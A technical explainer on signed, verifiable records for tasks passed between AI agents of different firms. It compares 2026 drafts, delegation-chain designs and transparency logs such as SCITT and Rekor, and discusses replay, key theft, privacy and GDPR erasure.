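### Checking the record

A has to check more than whether the signature is valid. The order of checks below is compiled from the drafts, and the error names are invented for this example because the drafts share no set of error codes.

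1. A's runtime unpacks the envelope and reads the record. If a field is missing, unknown or present twice, it returns `malformed`.
2. It checks that it supports the version and type, and otherwise returns `unsupported`.
3. It looks for the issuer and key identifier in its own list of trusted keys. If they are not there, it returns `unknown_key`.
4. It verifies the signature over the exact bytes received, and returns `bad_signature` if this fails.
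5. It compares the recipient with A's own name (`wrong_recipient`).
6. It compares the two times with A's clock, allowing for a small difference (`not_yet_valid` or `expired`).
7. It checks that the nonce belongs to a request that is still open (`replayed`).
8. It hashes A's copy of the request and compares the result with the request digest (`request_mismatch`).
9. It hashes the answer and compares the result with the output digest (`output_mismatch`).
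10. It checks the parents, the authority and the policy against A's own requirements (`missing_parent`, `unauthorised` or `policy_rejected`).

If all ten checks succeed, A's runtime closes the request, so that its nonce cannot work again, and passes the answer to the model.

The first three checks come before the signature because they take little compute and reject most bad records. Mih points out that an attacker could overwhelm the other side with requests, since producing them takes less compute than verifying them. The same applies to answers. Until the fourth check succeeds, though, anyone could have made up the fields. A must close the request last. If it did so at the seventh check, an attacker could send B's genuine record with a false answer attached. A would reject the false answer but use up the nonce, so it would also reject the true answer when it arrived.

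Now suppose that B really answered "15.20", and someone between the two firms changes the answer to "12.50". The record is unchanged, so the first eight checks succeed and the ninth returns `output_mismatch`. If the attacker also replaces the record's output digest with the digest of the false answer, the fourth check returns `bad_signature`, because the attacker cannot sign the changed record as B without B's private key.

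The second attack replays an old record without altering it. A asks for the price at 14:05, and B answers "12.50" in a record that is valid for half an hour. Supplier X then raises its price. At 14:20 A asks again in the same words, but an attacker blocks B's new answer and delivers the old answer and record instead. The signature is genuine, the recipient is right, the record has not expired, and the request digest matches because the wording is the same. Only the nonce differs, so the seventh check returns `replayed`. None of the seven steps in Chueayen's procedure checks age or reuse, so a verifier that did only what the draft requires would accept the old price.

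An auditor who examines the record two years later has to check whether it was valid when A relied on it, not whether it is valid now. Farley's advice to reject records after a day suits a program about to act, but an auditor who followed it would discard nearly all the evidence.

### Four drafts compared

The table lists the fields of four formats from 2026. All four are proposals by individuals, and the IETF has adopted none of them as a standard. The Farley column describes the April version, but Farley published a newer revision on 29 August.

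| | Farley | xkumakichi | Chueayen | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record covers | A decision to allow or refuse access to a tool | A tool call | A decision to let a request through to a model | A whole session |
| Input and output | Optional digest of associated data | Digests of both | Digest of the request only | Full text of both |
| Time | Time of issue | Time of completion | Time of issue | Optional times for the session and each entry |
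| Protection against replay | Age limit; nonce possible | Age limit and check for duplicates | Unique identifier, but no check of it | Unique identifier |
| Other party | Not named | Caller named, and may sign too | Client organisation named | No separate field |
| Policy | Optional digest | None | List of policy names | No separate field |
| Byte form | JCS | JCS | Own rules | Exact bytes in COSE |

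Each of the three smaller formats is a flat list of JSON fields with an Ed25519 signature, which a verifier can check offline once it has the right key. None comes with a claim that the content is true.

The three proposals have similar titles but record different things. In the valve dispute, A wants to show that B sent "12.50". Chueayen's record would show that B allowed A's request to go to a language model, but it has no field for the model's answer. Farley's would show that B's agent had permission to call the price tool, but it would cover the price only if B added the optional digest. xkumakichi's requires a digest of the result, so it would settle the dispute if A still had the text of that result.

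The proposals also conflict over what a record may contain. Farley and xkumakichi both forbid issuers to put raw prompts into a record, while Birkholz and colleagues record prompts, answers and reasoning in full, so no single record can satisfy both. B could still use both formats by keeping a full session record in its own archive and sending A a short record with a digest of the relevant part. xkumakichi describes a similar combination. Chueayen requires verifiers to reject any field they don't recognise, but Birkholz and colleagues let vendors add their own fields almost anywhere. Rejecting unknown fields prevents misunderstandings between A and B, but it would also make it hard for B to add a useful field before every partner had updated its software.

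The most distinctive feature of xkumakichi's draft is a second signature. The caller, A, can sign the same record that B's agent signs, so B can no longer claim to have done work that A never ordered. A's signature means only that A accepts the record as a description of the hand-over. A may not have checked the price or even seen the result. The draft also warns that two signatures made by the same operator do not count as two witnesses, and that A and B could together sign a description of something that never happened.

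Farley's draft lists working software, including a gateway that sits in front of MCP tools and a separate verifier, but both come from Farley's own organisations. xkumakichi has published a reference implementation, and Chueayen has published a set of valid and invalid test records. These let other developers try the formats, but they are not evidence that two unrelated firms already exchange such records.

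### Streamed answers

Agents often send an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing. B's runtime cannot compute the digest of the whole answer until the last piece is ready, so everything A reads before then is unsigned. This is dangerous if A acts before the answer is complete. For example, A may read "Supplier X charges 12.50 euros per valve" and place an order for 5,000 euros before the next piece adds "for orders above 10,000 euros".

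A can display the pieces as they arrive but wait for the signed record before ordering anything. This is the simplest solution, though it takes some time. For longer work, Birkholz and colleagues allow signatures at defined checkpoints and at the end of the conversation, but not at arbitrary moments in between. A finer scheme could use the fields already described. B would sign each piece together with a running number, a digest of everything sent so far, and, on the last piece, a final mark. If the connection broke after "per valve", A would have authentic pieces but no final mark, and would know that the answer was incomplete. The drawback is that every piece needs its own signature.

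### Missing records

Suppose B's agent queries C, which returns 15.20, and then a second tool, which returns 12.50. B keeps the second reply and deletes the first. Every record A receives is genuine and passes every check.

Linking the records does not fully solve this. Chueayen lets each record contain a digest of the previous one, so anyone who follows the whole sequence will notice if a record later goes missing. But B may never have linked the record of C's reply to the others, or never have made one. Numbering the records has the same weakness. A would notice that number 42 was missing between 41 and 43, but not that B had left something unnumbered or cut off the end of the series. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format has a field that names the recording tool separately from the agent, so that a relying party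 can judge how far to trust the recording. A separate tool helps against a misbehaving agent, but not against a dishonest firm B, which runs both the agent and the tool.

Chueayen proposes comparing B's records with a record that B does not produce. C has one, since it signed its reply to B and has probably billed for the query. If A's contract with B allows an auditor to ask C for its list, the missing 15.20 will appear on it. But the auditor has to know about C, and a tool that B never mentioned to anybody is much harder to find.

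There can also be a gap on A's side, if A sends a signed request and gets no signed reply. Mih's draft distinguishes three cases. A may be unable to confirm that the request arrived, B may have received it but not replied in time, or B may have expressly refused to sign. Only the second and third count against B, since the first may just be a broken connection. Mih's scheme doesn't treat a refusal to do the work as a gap, because B signs the refusal and gives the rule that led to it.

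## How can a task be traced through several agents?

B's signed record covers only B's part of the valve purchase. A's request, B's query to C, C's reply and B's answer each need a record, and an investigator has to combine the three firms' records. Two kinds of link make this possible. A delegation link leads from a piece of work back to the request that caused it, for example from B's query to A's request. A source link leads from an answer back to the material it is based on, for example from B's "12.50 euros" to C's reply. Delegation links are harder to secure, because a dishonest firm or a thief can gain by claiming an order that nobody placed.

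### Three ways to link the records

Liu and Yu compare three constructions for delegation links. In their terms, the parent is the firm that hands over a task and the child is the firm that takes it on, so A is B's parent and B is C's parent. Firms A, B and C sign the records $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ respectively.

Signatures on separate records are not enough to trace a task, because they don't show whether a record is missing. Suppose B passed the job to a subcontractor, D, and D queried C. If someone deleted D's record, B's and C's signatures would still verify, and C would seem to have worked directly for B.

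In a signed linked list, each record contains the digest of its parent's record, so $r_B$ contains $H(r_A)$ and $r_C$ contains $H(r_B)$. Each firm signs its own record with the digest inside. Anyone who deletes or alters a record breaks the link from the next one. Each record also states its depth in the chain, so nobody can cut off the earlier records and present B as the origin of the task.

The Merkle variant replaces the parent's digest with a single value computed from the whole chain so far. The software hashes the records, hashes those digests together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the Merkle root, is left. This lets a firm prove that a long chain contains a particular record by showing a few digests instead of the whole chain. Liu and Yu don't test this, because their verifier always reads the whole chain.

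The co-signed graph adds a signature from the parent. A and B both sign a manifest of the hand-over,

$$\tau = (\text{label},\; H(r_A),\; \bar{r}_B)$$

where $\bar{r}_B$ is B's complete record with the space for these two signatures left empty. The label prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in a different protocol. B then puts both signatures into its record and signs the result. Hand-overs between two agents of the same firm need only that firm's signature.

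### What a thief can do with B's key

Suppose C releases its confidential price list only for work that A has ordered. A thief who has copied B's signing key wants the list. If the firms use a linked list, the theft takes four steps:

1. The thief finds any record that A has signed. A's records travel with its requests, so B's files probably contain many.
2. The thief computes the digest of that record, which requires no key.
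3. The thief writes a new record in B's name for a query that nobody ordered, and enters the digest as its parent, along with the right depth and a fresh nonce.
4. The thief signs the new record with B's key.

C's verifier accepts the chain because B's signature is valid, A's record is genuine and matches the digest, and the depth is correct. None of these checks depends on A's consent. The Merkle variant changes only the second step. The thief has to compute a root instead of a single digest, but already has all the records needed.

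With a co-signed graph, the thief fails at the fourth step because the manifest also needs A's signature. The thief can't reuse an old signature from A, since the manifest contains every field of the new record, including its nonce. Liu and Yu prove that the thief's chance of success is negligible as long as the signature scheme and hash function are secure. The chance is 100% under the linked list and the Merkle variant.

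Their results for other thefts are less encouraging:

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | Name A as the parent of work that A never ordered | Succeeds | Fails |
| A's | Replace A's record after B has linked to it | Fails | Fails |
| Any one firm's | Rewrite an unbroken run of that firm's own records at the end of a chain | Succeeds | Succeeds |
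| Both A's and B's | Invent a hand-over from A to B | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A thief who has both keys can make both signatures, so a false hand-over looks exactly like a real one. The same is true if A and B collude, and then only evidence from outside the two firms could expose the lie.

Co-signing also has practical drawbacks. A's runtime must compare each manifest with the tasks A has handed out. If it signs whatever arrives, the thief can just ask it for a signature. A must also be online, because the hand-over fails if A refuses to sign or answers too late. And since the manifest contains the digest of B's output, A cannot sign until B has produced that output. B could finish the comparison only to find that A won't sign, so it would be wise for B to get a signed request before starting.

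### How the designs performed

Liu and Yu first gave their verifiers 27,000 faulty chains, in which they had removed records, moved them between chains or revised them after the fact. The verifiers accepted none. Liu and Yu acknowledge that this tests whether the code enforces its own rules against a fixed list of attacks, and is little evidence of how it would handle other attacks.

Checking the links in chains five records deep on a laptop took an average of 24.3 microseconds per hop for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. These times exclude the check of each record's main signature, but co-signing still takes very little computation.

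In a second test, three processes on one computer ran a complete task, acting as a parent agent, a child agent and a tool server. The parent found the child through A2A, the child called the tool through MCP, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the answer. All 30 tasks with co-signed records passed verification, and the verifier rejected a record made with the child's key alone. The co-signed tasks took 813.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 770.8 for tasks without evidence.

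The linked list averaged 826.2 milliseconds, even though it requires less work than co-signing. Averages over 30 tasks are evidently too rough to rank the designs by speed, and the times for individual steps are more informative. With co-signing, issuing the child's record took 11.6 milliseconds and complete verification took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 to write its answer.

In a third test, on three Amazon cloud servers in separate zones, all 1,000 valid co-signed chains verified. Issuing the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0, excluding TLS encryption, calls to a key-management service and the model's own response time. The system also rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a withdrawn key, and it stopped when the parent refused to sign. Neither test involved independent organisations, so the results show that the method is fast but not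 that firms could run it together. The parent's availability to sign will probably be a bigger problem than the delay.

### Who should sign?

Liu and Yu have each firm's runtime sign the records. This protects the records from a hijacked agent but not from a dishonest firm B, because B owns its runtime.

A cannot solve this by installing its own recorder at B. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, none of them can reach every part of it alone. Any evidence B cannot fabricate has to come from another party that dealt with B.

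*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign the record. When B's agent queries C, C would write a record with digests of the query and the reply, encrypt it for the agent's owner, sign the encrypted version and submit it to a public log. The agent has none of these keys, so a hijacked agent cannot forge or alter the record.

C needs the owner's public encryption key. If the agent supplied it, a hijacked agent could substitute an attacker's key. Figuera therefore puts the owner's key in the agent's access token, where the token issuer's signature protects it. In tests with a simulated log, creating a record took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28.

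Figuera's scheme protects owners from their own agents and from whoever hosts them, but A's problem is slightly different. B owns its agent, so A can read C's record only if B decrypts it. Figuera suggests that a later version could also encrypt records for a regulator, and the same technique could give A access.

The scheme has other weaknesses, most of which Figuera acknowledges. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no trace. C could also sign a false record, perhaps by arrangement with whoever operates the agent. If a task involved several services, the others would have no record to match the false one, which would be a reason for suspicion but not proof. The most immediate problem is that C does the extra work while the agent's owner gets the benefit. Figuera reports that no services have adopted the scheme, and thinks they might if the law required it or if payment systems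 settled only transactions with a record.

### When both firms sign

In Mih's bilateral exchange, A would sign its request and B would sign a statement, giving A evidence that it can read. B has to verify A's signature before doing anything consequential, at the point where the action takes effect. For the query to C, B has to run this check in the software that calls C's tool, because a check at the edge of B's network would not stop an agent inside the network from making an unauthorised call.

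B may issue only one signed statement per request. If B's agent made the same payment twice, no request would match the second payment, and A could show that it had ordered only one payment.

Mih's order of signing also avoids the risk that co-signing poses for B. A signs before B starts, so B can later prove that A ordered the comparison and on what terms. The thief with B's key would also need a signed request from A that named B, matched the action and had not expired.

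However, the draft covers only one boundary at a time. A and B get one set of statements, B and C get another, and Mih leaves the method of linking the two sets to a later version. B could include the digest of A's request in its own signed request to C. This would combine Mih's exchange with a linked list, but neither Mih nor Liu and Yu have specified or tested the combination.

A counterparty might also do the work and then withhold its signature. If B does this, A can register its own signed half with an outside log and note that B refused or failed to reply in time. The entry is evidence that A made the request, but it does not show what B did. Mih suggests that repeated failures should count against a firm's reputation, but this would matter only to firms that expect to do more business.

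Collusion is harder to deal with. If A and B signed matching statements about an invented purchase, perhaps to mislead A's lender, an auditor would have to look for the records that a real purchase leaves elsewhere, such as the supplier's delivery note.

### Finding the records later

Even if every firm involved keeps honest records, an auditor needs to know which records belong to the same task. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To find out which agent made the mistake, an auditor needs comparable records from all three.

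In their architecture, each participant records its own part of the task. There are four types of record:

| Record type | What it covers | Example from the valve purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | An employee tells A's agent to buy valves |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it took effect | C's tool answers B's query |
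| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and with which limits | A lets B's agent compare suppliers until 15:00 |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what a party may do, and what caused it | A manager raises the agent's spending limit to 5,000 euros |

An auditor can arrange records of the last type in sequence to work out how much A's agent was allowed to spend when it placed the order, even if the limit changed an hour later.

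Each request carries information, called the audit context, that links the records. It includes an identifier for the whole task, an identifier for the preceding event, the party acting and the party it acts for. It can also list everyone who has handled the task so far. B would receive this context from A, update it for the new step and pass it to C in an HTTP header or an access token. An auditor could then ask all three firms for their records of that task.

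The draft's sample identifiers are labels such as "int-001". A label helps an auditor find a record, but B could change the record and keep the label. If the identifier were a digest, the changed record would no longer match it, but a digest does little to help an auditor find records at a firm they don't know about. A working system would therefore need both.

Passing on the context also reveals business information. C could learn that A is B's customer and roughly how large the task is. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a firm could replace the list of earlier parties with an opaque identifier when a request leaves its network, and keep the key to it. If B did this, an auditor could still ask B to identify A, but C could no longer check for itself that A had ordered the work.

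The architecture also separates the agent from the service that records its actions, so action records should describe the request that arrived at C's tool, regardless of what B's agent reports sending. A firm may run the agent and the recorder in one process, but then both can fail or produce false information together. Kühlewind and Birkholz want such a firm to either use an independent recorder or register its records with a transparency log.

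Alternatively, each agent can keep its own record store and send copies of its records to its partner's store over their existing connection, with no outside storage. A would then hold B's records before any dispute began. The drawback is that every store belongs to a firm with an interest in the outcome.

The architecture cannot help if C refuses to record what happened at its tool, or if everyone involved colludes. The draft also leaves the record formats and the rules for passing on context to future work, so two firms could not build compatible systems from it today.

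### Branches and merged sources

Real tasks rarely form a chain. B's agent might query C and a second price tool, E, at the same time and combine their replies. Liu and Yu's co-signed graph leaves open how to check such a task, because their verifier follows one path from the first party to the last.

*Agent Transaction Protocol (ATP)* (Bates, 2026) proposes a format for these cases. Each signed record lists the digests of its parents, which may be requests, replies or earlier decisions. A's request would have no parents. B's queries to C and E would both list A's request, and B's answer would list both replies. The records cannot form a loop, because one of them would have to contain the digest of a record that did not yet exist.

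Bates works through an example with seven records signed by three organisations. An agent asks a broker which tools are available, chooses one, receives its result through the broker and writes an answer. The answer's record has two parents, the tool's result and the agent's choice of that tool. A reader of a log sorted by time could see that both came before the answer, but not that the answer drew on both.

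If B lists the replies from C and E, these links show that B claims to have used both, but not which one led the model to write "12.50".

No organisation in Bates's example signs another's records. ATP therefore has the same weakness as a linked list, in that someone who stole B's key could attach false work to any of A's records. Co-signing would prevent this, but only the delegation links need it, because A has to approve work done in its name. C has already signed its reply and doesn't have to approve B's use of it.

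Branching also lets an agent multiply a genuine request. B might turn A's one request into a hundred paid queries, each with a valid link to it. A verifier that sees one branch at a time won't detect this. Liu and Yu address this with a signed limit on the number of children and a verifier that counts them.

The more a task branches, the more likely it is that some record will be missing. Bates requires verifiers to report why they could not confirm a record. C's record is invalid if it fails a check, unresolved if the verifier cannot obtain it, and withheld if B declares that it is keeping the record confidential. A missing public key has its own category, since the signature might still be valid. A could decide to accept withheld records about B's supplier contracts but reject an answer with unresolved sources. The verifier cannot tell whether an unresolved record is temporarily unavailable,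 was deliberately hidden or was never written.

ATP is at the prototype stage. Its reference implementation passes Bates's own test cases, and Bates reports no production use.

### Firms that do not sign

For years to come, many tasks will pass through a firm that signs nothing. If that firm is C, B can sign a record of the reply it received, but this is only B's account of what C sent. A notary that takes part in B's connection to C, as in the TLSNotary protocol, could provide more independent evidence.

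If firm A cannot sign, Mih allows firm B to do the work and sign its own statement, provided B's policy permits this. B must mark the record as having reduced assurance so that nobody later mistakes it for one that both firms signed.

The firm without support may also be an intermediary, such as a marketplace that passes messages between A and B without signing them. A can still verify B's record. If the marketplace drops the audit context, the digest of A's request in B's record still links the record to the request. If the marketplace rewrites the request, the digests will differ, but A will not know who changed the request.

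A marketplace that supports ATP could sign a relay record stating that it forwarded the answer unchanged. The signature proves only that the marketplace made this claim, so Bates recommends also checking B's original signature. The verifier reports the claim as verified if the original confirms it, contradicted if the original differs, and merely asserted if the original is unavailable.

Allowing unsigned exchanges lets attackers pretend to be a firm that cannot sign. An attacker could remove B's signature, change the price and deliver the answer as if it came from an older system. Mih requires a firm to decide in advance when it will accept reduced assurance, and forbids its software to treat a missing signature as permission to do so. If a signed request doesn't match the action, the software must reject it instead of downgrading it.

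A can apply the same principle to answers by keeping a list of partners that are able to sign and rejecting any unsigned answer sent in their names. From anyone else, A might accept an unsigned price for a comparison but require a signed one before its agent spends 5,000 euros.

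## What does a shared log add, and what does it reveal?

B can sign conflicting records for the same request. Suppose the price turns out to be wrong and B's insurer asks what B told A. B can sign a second record, with "15.20" in it and 14:05 as the time of issue, and show the insurer that one. The second record verifies just as well as the original. A could expose it with its copy of the original, but the insurer may never talk to A. B can also withhold the record of C's reply.

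A transparency log makes this harder. It is an append-only list of signed statements, and its operator cannot alter or hide entries without leaving evidence. If the insurer accepts only records from the log, B has to register the second record too, and the log will show that it arrived weeks after 14:05.

The best-known shared log is Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A site's owner can search the list for certificates for their site that an authority issued to somebody else by mistake. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the protocol in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

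### How a log proves what it contains

The proofs rely on a Merkle tree, which the previous section introduced for a single chain of hand-overs. Here the tree covers the whole log. Take a log with four records, where $r_2$ is B's answer to A:

```
           R4
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
     r0  r1  r2  r3
```

The letters $a$ to $d$ are the digests of the four records. Hashing $a$ and $b$ together gives $g$, hashing $c$ and $d$ gives $h$, and hashing $g$ and $h$ gives the root $R_4$. The operator signs the root and the number of entries. (Before hashing, Laurie and colleagues' software puts one byte in front of a record and a different byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record.)

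To prove that B's record is in the log, the operator sends A the digests $d$ and $g$. This is the inclusion proof. A hashes its own copy of the record to get $c$ and then computes

$$h = H(c \,\Vert\, d), \qquad R_4 = H(g \,\Vert\, h)$$

If the result equals the signed root, the log contains the record. A copy with "15.20" would have a different $c$ and therefore a different root.

A also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log since it last looked. Suppose A last saw the log when it had three records. The third record had nothing to pair with then, so the root was $R_3 = H(g \,\Vert\, c)$. The operator now sends a consistency proof made up of $g$, $c$ and $d$. A recomputes the old root from $g$ and $c$, and the new root from all three digests. Since the same $g$ and $c$ produce both roots, the first three records haven't changed.

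Doubling the size of the log adds only one digest to an inclusion proof. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 digests, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each, because $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion. A consistency proof needs at most one more digest than an inclusion proof.

### Catching a log that shows two histories

An operator who colludes with B can keep two trees, one with "12.50" for A and one with "15.20" for the insurer. Each tree has its own signed root, and every proof against that root succeeds. Engineers call this equivocation. Laurie and colleagues concede that equivocation defeats their checks and that clients therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

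Anyone who compares the two roots will discover the fraud, because the same number of entries in a log cannot have two different roots. Outside parties called witnesses can do this routinely. A witness stores the last root it saw and requires a consistency proof before it signs a new one. If A and the insurer both require signatures from four of the same five witnesses, at least three witnesses would have to sign both histories for the fraud to work. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF working-group draft, applies this idea to web certificates, each of which would contain signatures from outside parties who check the issuer's log.

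Witnesses check how the log grows, but somebody also has to read the entries. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of the programming language Go, whose log contains the digest of every published module. A module's maintainers can get an alert when a version they didn't release appears in the log. B could watch for records in its own name in the same way. If B's partners accepted only registered records, the thief who had B's key in the previous section would have to register the forgeries, where B could find them.

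### From signed statement to log receipt

In June 2026 the IETF published RFC 9943, a standards-track specification for logging signed statements of many kinds. In it, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Their use cases come from software, though the specification allows others. Applied to B's answer, it would work like this:

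1. The operator registers its own rules in the log. They consist of a registration policy, which determines what the log accepts, and a list of trust anchors, the keys or authorities that the operator accepts without further proof.
2. B signs its record in a COSE envelope, whose protected header names the issuer and a subject, such as an identifier for A's task. If the contents are too large or too sensitive to send, B signs a digest of them instead.
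3. B submits the record. A can also do this on B's behalf.
4. The service verifies the signature, traces B's key to a trust anchor and checks that the required headers are there.
5. It applies the latest policy in the log, which might require every record to name a recipient.
6. It adds the record to the log and returns a log receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
7. B attaches the log receipt to the envelope's unprotected header, which leaves B's own signature intact. Anyone with the service's public key can then check the log receipt offline.

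Because the policy is in the log, an auditor can repeat the service's checks and find out whether the service accepted anything against its own rules. B can also register the same record with several services and attach all their log receipts. A separate draft specifies the programming interface, which the next section covers.

SCITT requires that a log not equivocate, meaning that it must not show different histories to different parties, but lets each operator choose how to prevent this. A log receipt must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional. A firm choosing a service should ask who witnesses its log, because SCITT does not specify this.

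Sigstore's log, called Rekor, is already in wide use for software. It differs from SCITT in several ways:

| | SCITT | Rekor |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A specification that any operator can implement | A public service, with software for running a private copy |
| What it accepts | COSE-signed statements that meet the operator's policy | In version 2, signed digests and DSSE attestations |
| Time | The service records when it registered a statement | In version 2, a separate service issues timestamps |
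| Storage of contents | The service may keep the statement or only a digest | In version 2, users keep their own attestations |

Version 2 of Rekor dropped support for COSE entries, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, so B could not submit a SCITT statement to it unchanged. Sigstore launched version 2 in October 2025, with witnessing to be added later. It had planned to make this version the default but has since decided to stay with version 1 for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires changes to client software, and the move to quantum-resistant signatures will require more. Version 2 remains available as an option, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one project that uses it by default.

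### What a log receipt leaves open

A false price can have a valid log receipt. Birkholz and colleagues explain that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. The service may be unable to read the statement, since B may encrypt it.

B can also register some records and withhold others. The SCITT specification therefore advises relying parties not to accept statements without a log receipt from a service they trust. This gives B a reason to register the answer it sends to A, because B wants A to accept it. It gives B no reason to register C's reply of 15.20, which B would prefer nobody to see, so that reply will be in the log only if C registers it.

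The log also shows only the latest time at which B could have signed a record. If the log registered the record at 14:06, B must have signed it by then but could have done so much earlier. The nonce from A's request sets the earliest time, since B couldn't have copied a random value before A sent it. The entries may not be in the order in which B signed them, unless the registration policy guarantees this.

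A dishonest B could prepare by registering both versions of its answer at 14:06. The log would then contain two genuine records, each with a genuine receipt. An auditor would notice if both records had the same subject, but B chooses the subjects. A policy that derived the subject from A's signed request would prevent B from choosing it.

Offline checks don't detect later corrections. B can replace a mistaken record by registering a new one under the same subject, but the old record's log receipt still verifies. A has to consult the log to learn of the correction.

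### What the entries give away

If B's full records were in a public log, its competitors could see who its customers are and how often each one asks for prices. Logging only digests hides most of this, but not all. With Sigstore's usual method, the signer's certificate contains an email address and goes into a public log. In a post on privacy, Sigstore reports that one contributor found 112 entries under his address, and that the log can expose addresses that GitHub keeps hidden. Anyone can easily search the entire log through a public database (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025, *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*). Even if B's certificate named only the firm, a competitor could still count B's answers hour by hour.

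Digests of guessable values, such as B's prices, are a further risk, because a public log would give everyone a digest to test guesses against. The usual remedy is a salt, a secret random value $s$ that B hashes together with the answer $m$:

$$H(s \,\Vert\, m)$$

A random 128-bit salt makes guessing infeasible, because an outsider would have to guess the salt as well as the price. B sends the salt to A along with the answer, and either firm can later show the salt to an auditor. A fresh salt for each value is better than one secret key for all values, because an auditor who received the key to check one price could use it to test guesses about every other price.

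The nonce in B's example record does the same job, as long as outsiders don't know the nonce and B logs only a digest of the whole record. If B logs the record itself, anyone can test guesses about the output against the output digest.

Firms also need to filter their records before adding them to a log. *Soei* (2026) describes a prototype recorder for AI agents that write software. In tests on five months of one developer's sessions, 1,326 raw records from 16 of 45 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access tokens. The agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands. With a filter running before storage, none of these matches reached the final ledger, but a filter can only remove what it recognises. In a public log, anyone could read a missed secret and try to use it until its owner replaced it.

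### Showing only part of a signed description

B may want to show a partner only some of the signed fields. An ordinary signature doesn't allow this, because it fails if a field is missing. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), a standards-track IETF specification known as SD-JWT, solves this with salted digests.

Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, apply SD-JWT to the Agent Card, the description that an A2A agent publishes of its skills and how to reach it. Their example is a route-planning agent whose card comes from a registry:

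1. The registry generates a salt for the field "skills".
2. It puts the salt, the field's name and its contents into a list called a disclosure. The contents here are two skills, planning routes around traffic and drawing custom maps.
3. It encodes the disclosure as text and computes the digest.
4. It enters the digest in the card in place of the skills, and treats six other fields the same way, including the agent's provider and its security requirements.
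5. It signs the card and gives it to the agent with all seven disclosures.
6. The agent shows a partner the signed card and only those disclosures that this partner may see. It also proves that it holds the private key belonging to the card, so nobody can use a copied card.
7. The partner hashes each disclosure and looks for the result in the card.

The partner can be sure that the registry signed the skills, and learns nothing about the other six fields except that they exist.

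The draft still has errors that would matter in practice. Its examples use the same salt for several fields, so a partner who received the skills would know the salt for the hidden fields and could test guesses about them. In step 3 the registry hashes the encoded text, but under the draft's instructions verifiers hash the decoded text. Software that followed both would reject every genuine disclosure. These errors are probably slips, and easy to fix.

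The claim that different partners cannot link their dealings with the same agent is a bigger problem, because two partners could compare the agent's identifier, name and public key, which are always visible. The identifier also has to stay the same when the registry issues a new card.

B could use the same technique in a logged record, for instance to hide the recipient from everyone except an auditor. The IETF's draft *SD-CWT* (2026) adapts the technique to CBOR, the data format that SCITT uses.

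### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, often entitles people to have their personal data erased, but a log is supposed to keep everything. Records between firms can contain personal data too, for example if they name the employee who approved a purchase or a supplier who trades under his own name.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed a similar conflict in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) concern blockchains, but other logs that never delete entries raise the same problem. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejects the view that a ledger's immutability overrides the GDPR. It adds that transaction identifiers, event logs and similar traces can be personal data if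 they identify someone directly or indirectly.

According to the trade site PPC Land (2026), the final guidelines generally treat hashing data without a salt or key as insufficient and call for the salt or key to be kept off the chain. They also warn that encryption can become obsolete, which would affect the encrypted records that Figuera proposes to put in a public log.

The safest design for B is therefore to log only a salted digest and keep the text and the salt elsewhere. If someone has a right to erasure, B deletes both and asks A to do the same. Nobody can then recover the text by testing guesses against the digest. It is less clear whether the remaining digest still counts as personal data. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) lists this among the outstanding questions after a recent judgment of the EU's highest court. It also cites the EDPB's view that correcting personal data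 may sometimes require erasure. In such a case, SCITT's usual way of correcting an entry, which is to add a newer one that supersedes it, would not be enough.

A log's operator can also remove an entry. The tree needs only the entry's digest, so the operator can publish the digest instead, and the proofs for all other entries still work. Sigstore discusses this possibility but warns that attackers could use it to hide their tracks. It suggests that monitors check for a genuine request from the person concerned, and that the operator wait a while before removing anything.

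### Log or private exchange?

A and B could do without a log and keep each other's signed records. This gives A most of what it needs in a dispute with B, because A holds B's signed "12.50" and B cannot take it back. A log is mainly useful when an outsider such as the insurer has to rely on the records, or when B needs to check whether someone else is signing in its name.

Private records also need little storage or computing time. In the tests of *Soei*, the five months of agent activity produced 42,398 events. They fitted into a tamper-evident ledger of about 15 megabytes, which a laptop verified in a third of a second. This ledger belonged to one developer and had no witnesses or outside users, so its size and verification time are only lower limits for a log that firms share.

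Using a shared log also takes longer. Sigstore says Rekor's version 2 needs a few seconds to respond because it batches entries, whereas Liu and Yu's verifier checked a co-signed chain in about five milliseconds. A's agent could place small orders based on B's signature alone and collect the log receipt afterwards, but wait for the receipt before spending 5,000 euros.

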